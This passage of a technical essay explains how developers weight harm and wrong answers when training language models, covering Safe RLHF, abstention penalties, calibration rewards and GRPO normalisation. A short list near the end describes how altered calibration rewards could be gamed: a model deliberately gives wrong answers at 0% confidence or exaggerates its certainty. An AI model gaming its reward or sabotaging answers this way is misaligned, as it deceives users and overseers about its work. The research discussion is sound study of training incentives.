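where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If it is below, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness. The first round started with λ = 1 and α = 0.01, so an average cost 2 points above the limit would have raised λ by about 2% in one update.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

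The results are now mainly of historical interest. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model, and after three rounds reduced its harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% of their evaluation prompts. In human evaluators' comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score from chess based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model themselves and trained it on prompts that exposed new weaknesses, so the limit on cost can't explain all of the improvement.

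"Safe RLHF" also compares its method with models trained using seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, as judge, still preferred the answers from the Safe RLHF model.

This is slightly surprising, because in theory a fixed weight can do as well as a changing one. If training finds the best policy within the limit and λ settles at some value, the same policy is best for a fixed weight equal to that value. Either the right weight lay between the fixed weights tested, or adjusting the weight helps because real training stops before it reaches the best policy. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the first is, Safe RLHF is mainly a convenient way to search for a weight.

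### The price behind a limit

A limit doesn't avoid an exchange rate. It makes training find one. Suppose the best reward a model can attain is the square root of its average cost c. With a limit of 0.04 on the average cost, the best attainable reward is 0.2. The multiplier equals the extra reward from a slightly looser limit, per unit of extra cost, which is the slope of the square root:

λ = 1 / (2√c) = 1 / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5

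With a limit of 0.01, the best reward is 0.1 and the multiplier is 5. Training with a fixed weight of 2.5 would produce the same average harm score as the limit of 0.04, and a fixed weight of 5 would produce the same score as the limit of 0.01. The developer who tightened the limit from 0.04 to 0.01 therefore doubled the weight on harm, perhaps without knowing either weight.

Fixed limits and fixed weights have different effects when models improve. Suppose better methods double the reward attainable at every level of harm c, from √c to 2√c. If the developer keeps the limit on average harm at 0.04, the weight on harm needed to meet it rises from 2.5 to 5. If the developer keeps the weight at 2.5, average harm rises from 0.04 to 0.16, so the more capable model does four times as much harm. That might be acceptable if people think 2.5 is the right weight, since the model also provides much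 more help. But a developer who thinks the public should not have to bear more than a certain level of harm would want the limit.

Choosing a limit is therefore a value judgement, just like choosing a weight. Dai and colleagues could justify a limit of 0 as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, but a limit of −3 has no such natural meaning. Limits have a practical advantage when developers can express them in familiar terms. People can probably discuss whether to allow harmful answers in 2% or 0.2% of replies more easily than whether a unit of cost should offset 2.5 units of reward.

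### What an average hides

A limit on the average cost also allows rare, severe harm. For example, suppose two models each write 1,000 answers. The first gives 100 answers with a cost of 1, the second gives one answer with a cost of 100, and all their other answers cost 0. Both average 0.1, so they either both meet a limit on the average or both exceed it. In Safe RLHF, safe answers also have negative costs, so very safe answers to some users can offset a dangerous answer to another.

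The medicines example has the same problem. If the average safety score must be at least 4, the best policy gives the complete answer 60% of the time and refuses the other 40%. Its average helpfulness is 6, compared with 4 for the partial answer. Like the weighted sum, a limit on the average therefore fails to select the partial answer, which a limit on each answer would select.

Developers also have to estimate the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final safety test. During training, they add a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost, which makes the limit stricter. In the final test, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found"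 instead of a model.

Suppose the test uses 1,000 answers with an average cost 0.1 below the limit and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound is about 0.004 above the limit, so the model fails. With 2,000 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about 0.03 below the limit, and the model would pass. The developers choose the confidence level, and the proof limits the probability of returning a model that breaks the constraint.

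This is a useful safeguard against chance, but it still applies to the average. If a severe harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. The researchers also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels. The guarantee therefore applies to a limit on a scale with an arbitrary zero, so it is hard to know what a model that passes has achieved.

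In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Their ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. The model with one answer costing 100 wouldn't dominate the model with 100 answers costing 1, because it is more likely to exceed a cost of 50.

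The constraint they train with is weaker than that. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, compare the two lists place by place, and add up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower. Places where its cost is higher count as 0. The total must reach some minimum. In the example, the model with the single severe answer is better by 1 at 99 of the 1,000 places, so its total is 99, or 0.099 per answer. It would meet a minimum of 0.05 per answer despite the answer that costs 100, so the constraint doesn't guarantee the protection against extreme harm that motivates it. The researchers report that their models were about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests.

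They also discuss spectral risk measures, which are averages that give more weight to the highest costs. One example is the average cost of the worst 1% of answers, which is 1 for the model with 100 mildly harmful answers and 10 for the model with one severe answer. A limit of 5 would allow the first model and reject the second. The developer has to decide what share of answers to count as the worst. The measure also works only if the cost model gives severe harms much higher costs than mild ones, which a cost model based on how consistently raters choose may not do.

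### Fixed penalties

Multipliers can be hard to control. Agnihotri notes that methods based on them often meet their constraints poorly or oscillate during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

They prove that a large enough λ keeps the policy close to the limit. The argument is simple if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. Breaking the limit can gain at most R in reward, so a policy that exceeds the limit by more than R/λ loses more than it could gain. To keep the excess below 0.01 when R is 10, λ has to be 1,000. (The theorem also allows rewards as low as −R, but λ then has to be twice as large.)

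The square-root example shows why the penalty needn't be exact. With a limit of 0.04, any λ above 2.5 means that exceeding the limit lowers the penalized reward, so 3 and 300 lead to the same best policy. If λ is only 2, the best policy exceeds the limit, with an average cost of 0.0625. The developer therefore only needs to know that the penalty is above the multiplier. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ instead of the large value in the theorem, and their limit also applies to the average cost.

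They also object to Safe RLHF's cost model. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push the most harmful of several safe answers above 0, into the unsafe range. Dai and colleagues' formula weakens this argument because every comparison also includes the labels of both answers, so each label counts four times when there are five answers. If the model could set every score freely, safe answers would stay below 0. But the cost model did misclassify about 4% of answers in the first round and about 15% in the next two. Pandit and colleagues also found that it gave an "unsafe" score of 0.80 to an answer that advised a user to call a locksmith.

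Their replacement is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which gives each answer a cost between 0 and 1. This makes the meaning of a zero cost clearer, but the cost now measures how sure the classifier is that an answer is unsafe. A rude remark and instructions for a weapon can both score near 1, so the cost leaves out the information most needed to penalize worse harms more heavily. Human evaluators still preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons.

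### Setting the price after training

Developers can also apply a multiplier without changing the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have a model write several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. To find λ, they sample answers to a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost at different values of λ. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that keeps the average cost within the limit. They call this value a "shadow price for harmfulness".

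For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the penalty weight λ was 0.6. With λ = 0, the selected answers were very harmful, and with λ = 2, they were less helpful but only slightly safer than at 0.6. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of all the methods tested, so choosing among a model's existing answers didn't fully replace training.

These results come from separate models that scored helpfulness and harm. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, changing λ hardly affected its ratings. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini was mostly judging overall quality. That is plausible, but the scoring models may also be detecting differences that matter little to people. Human ratings would help settle this.

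The penalty weight also depends on the prompts used to find it. If real users make more dangerous requests than the sample contains, a weight of 0.6 may be too low to meet the limit. The researchers suggest recalculating the weight on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher results, though they don't prove that this is enough.

Developers can check an explicit weight on harm against people's judgements. If the weight is 0.6, an answer that is 1 unit more harmful scores higher overall if it is more than 0.6 units more helpful. Developers could show people pairs of answers near this threshold and ask which one the assistant should give. If most people chose the safer answer, the developers could tighten the limit on harm and recalculate the weight without retraining the model.

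## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

For factual questions, developers can sometimes work out the weight on mistakes from what a mistake costs. Suppose an assistant gets +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for abstention, meaning a reply such as "I don't know". (The developer fixes λ here, unlike the Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF.) If an answer has probability q of being correct, giving it earns on average

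q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is the indifference point from the driving examples, with abstention in place of the parked car.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being correct exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
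| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −19.2 |

### From stakes to a penalty

λ is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a correct one, with both measured against abstention. Suppose a plumber asks which part fits a boiler. If the assistant abstains, the plumber spends 10 minutes looking it up. A correct answer saves those 10 minutes. A wrong one costs 100 minutes in total, because the plumber has to return the part and then look it up anyway. Compared with abstention, a correct answer gains 10 minutes and a wrong one loses 90, so λ is 9 and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

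Now suppose the manual is missing and the plumber would need an hour to identify the part alone, while a wrong answer still takes up 100 minutes in total. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer saves 60 minutes and a wrong one loses 40, so λ is about 0.67 and the threshold falls to 40%. This is only because abstaining has become worse. A developer who considered only the harm from mistakes would make the assistant too cautious with users who have nowhere else to ask.

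Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis and λ = 1 for homework help, and say that λ should also reflect the effort of checking answers. They offer these figures as illustrations and don't derive them. A λ of 100 may suit a patient who can easily see a doctor but be far too high for one who can't.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Most benchmarks for language models set λ to 0, giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gives any credit for abstaining. They argue that this scoring is why models keep inventing facts, since developers choose training methods that do well on these tests. Better models would still have an incentive to guess, because they can't know some answers, such as the birthday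 of someone who never published it.

They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the formula above solved for λ. A threshold of t = 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, which would correspond to t ≈ 0.67, but the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3.

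The *Nature* version mostly frames this incentive as a reward for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so the threshold is unchanged. For t = 0.75, "abstaining earns 75% of the marks" is probably easier to understand than "mistakes lose 3 points".

Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told candidates so in advance. Kalai and colleagues think announcing the penalty matters more than choosing exactly the right one. If the threshold is stated, one model can in principle do best at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different penalty, so developers would have to agree on which penalty is right.

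The penalty for a wrong answer can change which of two models scores higher. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points per mistake. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%.

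This makes tests fairer, but in ordinary use people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the developer still has to choose a default.

### Models that hear about the penalty

Models don't always act on a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a mistake, and tested them on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question when the penalty is 100, so it would do much better by never answering.

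Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response in February 2026. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but every model's total score was still below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. The difference between the two studies may come from the newer models or from the more obscure questions in SimpleQA. In both studies, models answered far too often when the penalty was high.

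One simple fix was to have each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this reduced mistakes but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the fix raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores as well.

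### A separate model for each penalty

Developers can also put λ into the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues call this Reinforced Hesitation and trained a separate model for each value of λ. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

With λ = 0, the model answered nearly everything and got about 16% wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and 95% of the answers it gave were correct. With λ = 10, it abstained on about a third of all puzzles, and more than 99% of its answers were correct.

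With λ = 20, the model stopped answering altogether, though the formula doesn't imply that it should. The model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even when each mistake lost 20 points, while a model that always abstains gets 0. A model of the same size could therefore have done better with λ = 20, but training failed to find that policy, much like the car that stays parked because it drives badly at the start. The λ = 10 model nearly stopped answering too. Early in training it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but this later fell to 10%.

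They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions. The last two columns of the table show the published results with two different penalties applied.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 | Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
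| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed almost half the mistakes and lost only one correct answer in a hundred. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 mistakes per hundred questions but lost about 25 correct answers, or about 7 for each mistake avoided. The second increase is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 7 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

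### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward r for abstaining. If q is the probability that an answer is correct, answering scores 2q − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining scores when q is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, and added "I don't know" as a fifth.

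| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row matches the formula. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never better than guessing at a 25% threshold, and neither model abstained.

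Granite's behavior in the last row was nearly optimal under this scoring, although it looks poor. Abstaining on every question earns 30 points per hundred questions, while behaving as in the row above would have earned 15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78, or about 32. A weak model may have few answers worth giving at a 65% threshold, so a developer who finds it unacceptable for the model to abstain on everything has to lower the threshold or use a better model. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

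Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. On maths questions without options, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, and after training with r = −0.25 it never abstained. To get it to abstain, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". These random examples taught the model to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on. With r = −0.5, that model abstained on 39% of the questions, but got only 35% right and 26% wrong, while the one that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Under the r = −0.5 scoring, the first model gets about −10 points per hundred questions and the second gets 32.

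### One model for every threshold

Training a new model for each λ is impractical if every user has different stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues tried putting a randomly chosen λ into each training prompt so that one model could learn to adjust to different values. That model's abstention rate on maths problems rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated λ went from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

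He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, got a larger response. They remove a normalisation step in the training algorithm that cancels much of the difference between small and large penalties, and which they blame in part for earlier failures. They also scale down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalty t/(1 − t) becomes very large. For example, multiplying the scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, which leaves the threshold unchanged and keeps every penalty below 1.

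Their model based on Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions when prompted for 10% confidence and on 49% when prompted for 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81% on average over eight benchmarks, still short of the 90% requested. They compared it with TruthRL, which trains with a fixed λ of 1. TruthRL's abstention rate hardly changed with the requested threshold, as expected, because that λ always rewards a 50% threshold.

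The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, learned to estimate whether its answers were right much better in maths than in factual recall. This difference doesn't show in He and colleagues' pooled results, where the model's accuracy fell short of the requested level by only 0.1 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the average shortfall was 37 points. When the model had to answer every question in that set, it was right only 8% of the time. Even with abstention allowed, its average score there was −0.13, lower than if it had always abstained.

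Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested Qwen3-14B on trivia at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in training. They used the same scores of 1 − t, −t and 0. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and the score on a second set, NQ-Open.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of those answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
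| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Separate model that decides which answers to show | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the excessive answering, but it scored barely better than never answering on TriviaQA and slightly worse on NQ-Open. Each variant had only three training runs, and the differences between variants were too uncertain to show which changes helped. The separate selector did better on both datasets, though it still scored worse than never answering on NQ-Open.

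### What the threshold assumes

The formula uses q, the true chance that an answer is correct. A model's confidence can stand in for q only if it is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only 75% of them are, a model that answers at λ = 9 earns 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5 points per answer on average, and would do better to abstain. A model calibrated on one dataset can be miscalibrated on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA, and its estimates didn't transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

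Calibration also isn't sufficient. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but it never answers if the confidence threshold is 75%. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones might be certain of its answers to many of the same questions.

A single λ penalizes all mistakes equally. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure of a drug dose, with a 4% chance of a harmless rounding error and a 1% chance of a tenfold overdose. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a rounding error loses 1 and an overdose loses 500, answering averages 0.95 − 0.04 − 5 = −4.09 points. The assistant should abstain, but a rule with λ = 9 would tell it to answer, because 95% is above its 90% threshold. The rule should instead weigh each kind of mistake by its probability and severity, which brings back the problem of setting penalties for severe harms.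 Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories also leave out useful replies such as a hedged guess or a request for more detail.

The training reward also depends on the grader. Terven and colleagues graded each answer by matching it to a list of accepted ones, then had a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The automatic grader had marked 62 of these as wrong, but 40 of the 62 were correct. They chose the 150 responses to include a mix of cases, so these figures don't estimate the overall error rate. Their main result for TriviaQA still held after the corrections.

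Grading errors matter more as λ rises. If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers at random, an answer with probability q of being correct gets credit with probability 0.95q. At λ = 9, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when q is above 94.7%, instead of 90%. Above λ = 19, abstaining is always better, even when the answer is certain to be right. A developer who sets λ to 100 with such a grader would therefore teach the model to always abstain. A grader that accepts some wrong answers lowers the threshold for answering, and may reward the kinds of wrong answers it accepts. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to maths problems.

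### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can give its best answer with a confidence c and leave the decision to the user. He and colleagues compare their method with one of this kind, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Its reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is correct with probability q, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. With a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40 and reporting 50% earns 0.45. At the best report the reward is q², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

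Training on RLCR's reward is like preparing for a user whose abstention threshold t could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the user sees the answer only if c is at least t, and scores it 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. The average score over all thresholds is cy − c²/2. Twice that is 2cy − c², which equals the RLCR reward because y is always 0 or 1.

Small changes to the formula make it possible to game:

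- **Dropping the first y.** If only the accuracy of the confidence counts, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.
- **Weighting the confidence term too heavily.** If the reward is y − 2(c − y)², an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right averages −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model does better by sabotaging any answer that is less than 50% likely to be correct. With a weight of 1 or less, this never pays.
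- **Using the plain distance between c and y instead of its square.** A model that is 70% sure then loses 0.42 on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty, so it learns to exaggerate.

In He and colleagues' comparison, neither approach was clearly better. RLCR had the higher pooled score with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 vs. 0.214), but training on stated thresholds did better with the larger one (0.261 vs. 0.236). RLCR's model reported confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish a penalty of 10 from a penalty of 100.

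Even the correct formula gives little protection when mistakes do the most harm. Penalties above 9 all correspond to thresholds above 90%, which make up only a tenth of the range that RLCR averages over. A model that reports 99% when the true figure is 90% loses (0.99 − 0.90)², or about 0.008 points, in training. A user who gains 1 point from a correct answer and loses 50 from a wrong one has a threshold of 98%, so they would accept that answer and lose 4.1 points on average.

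## How training algorithms change the intended weights

He and colleagues had to remove a normalisation step before their model responded well to stated penalties. The step comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and that many developers now use to train language models. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the reward function scores each answer.
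2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, roughly in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, one abstention and one error. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. The table shows the advantages, computed with the sample standard deviation.

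| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each correct answer | +0.78 | +0.57 | +0.51 |
| Abstention | −0.26 | +0.36 | +0.49 |
| Error | −1.31 | −1.49 | −1.50 |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 9 barely lowers the error's advantage, which cannot fall below −1.5 in a group of four, however large the penalty. The effect on abstention is much larger, as training goes from mildly discouraging it to encouraging it. The advantage of a correct answer over an abstention also shrinks from 1.04 to 0.21, even though their rewards stay the same.

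*TIAR* (2026) reports this kind of side effect from raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions within GRPO. Abstention improved slightly, but accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with fixed rewards, because the higher abstention reward also shifted the advantages of correct and wrong answers.

GRPO preserves the exchange rate between penalties and rewards within a single group. At λ = 9, the gap between an abstention and an error is still nine times the gap between a correct answer and an abstention. But each group gets its own scale factor, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires the same scale factor for every prompt. If a developer sets a large penalty to make one kind of prompt count for more than another, GRPO mostly undoes that effect.

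### When the size of the penalty cancels

If a group contains only two distinct rewards, the penalty has no effect at all. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, prove this for a group of G answers with k abstentions and G − k errors:

- The mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G.
- Each abstention is above the mean by λ(G − k)/G, and each error is below it by λk/G.
- The standard deviation, here dividing by G, is λ√(k(G − k))/G.
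- Each abstention therefore has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each error −√(k/(G − k)).

λ appears in every deviation and in the standard deviation, so it cancels. The same happens in a group of correct answers and errors. The penalty can therefore influence the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes, and a model that never abstains gets the same training whether an error costs 1 point or 1,000.

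Penalties for severe harms have the same problem. If 15 answers in a group of 16 score 0 and one is harmful, the harmful answer's advantage is about −3.9 whether it scores −1 or −1,000. If all 16 answers are equally harmful, every advantage is 0, so training may not correct the model on the prompts where it behaves worst.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out what this does to the confidence threshold. Suppose a model almost always abstains on some question, so that a group rarely contains more than one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. If it is correct with probability q, the average push towards answering is

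(2q − 1)√(G − 1)

which is positive only when q is above one half. Whatever λ the developer chose, the algorithm behaves as though it were 1. With λ = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, but training encourages it to answer at 60%. In tests on a small answer-or-abstain module attached to a language model, Che and colleagues found that penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push when answers were this rare.

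When answers are more common, λ does affect training, pushing the model back towards abstaining. For questions with q between one half and the intended threshold, the pushes towards answering and abstaining balance at an answering rate proportional to 1/G. The group size G, which developers usually choose for computational reasons, therefore determines how often the model abstains on these questions.

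A small penalty can cause the opposite error, making the model abstain too often. Yang and colleagues trained models to search Wikipedia and answer questions, with a penalty of λ = 0.1. At that penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 9% likely to be right. But with GRPO's normalisation, the model abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. An effective threshold of 50% would explain this, since one of their starting models got only 17–19% of the test questions right.

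### Leaving out the division

One fix is to subtract the mean but skip the division. Yang and colleagues did this and could again control how often their model abstained. As λ rose from 0 to 0.2, the model abstained on 31% to 45% of questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

Skipping the division also helps with learned reward models. If four answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, normalisation gives them the same advantages as scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30, even if the small differences are only noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were rare and free of noise.

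But the division keeps updates at a similar size however large or small the rewards are, and removing it can leave a small reward with too little influence. This may have happened in *GDPO* (2026), where Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the right format. Without the division, none of the model's outputs had the right format in the final test.

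Penalties can also have more effect than intended without any division. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, the model's typical probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties on hard questions had taught it to abstain in general.

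A model that has nearly stopped answering recovers slowly because updates to its probability of answering, p, are proportional to p(1 − p). When p is close to 0, a correct answer barely changes it, and the usual limit on drift from the starting model weakens by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in this way and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with λ = 20 may also have stopped answering for this reason.

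Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and report its confidence during training, as in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. They would apply the penalty only when deciding whether to show the answer to a user, so that normalisation during training can't change it.

### Weighting good and bad samples differently

A developer could also keep the division and restore the penalty afterwards by multiplying every negative advantage by a number c. If the model nearly always abstains, a lone answer then has an advantage of √(G − 1) when correct and −c√(G − 1) when wrong. On average, training pushes the model towards answering when q is above c/(1 + c), so c = 9 brings back the 90% threshold.

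Giving negative advantages a larger weight works badly in some groups, because the sign of an answer's advantage depends on the other answers. If three answers are correct and the fourth is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −1.5. Multiplying by 9 gives −13.5, so a harmless "I don't know" is penalized as heavily as an error would be in its place. KTO's separate weights avoid this because they depend on each answer's own label.

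When every answer in a group fails, a different baseline can restore the penalty for bad answers. Yang and colleagues studied search results that contained many copies of a false claim. For each question, they also sampled answers using an unaltered set of documents, and their baseline could mix the average rewards of the two groups. Suppose every answer in the altered group scores −1 and the unaltered group averages 0.6. An equal mixture gives a baseline of −0.2, so each failed answer gets an advantage of −0.8, instead of the 0 it would get if the baseline were the altered group's average alone. The method requires an easier version of the same question, which developers can construct more readily for search than for most harms.

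### Normalising each reward separately

When developers have several rewards, they usually add them up before applying GRPO. Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that this discards information. Suppose two answers can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though the better answer now succeeds on both counts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two answers, normalisation keeps only which one scored higher.

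Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂)/sd₂

An answer that beats the other on one reward now gets an advantage of 0.71, and one that beats it on both gets 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts, which keeps the size of updates steady.

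The table shows some of the results. An answer counted as too long if it exceeded 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
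| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Too long | 14.2% | 14.3% |
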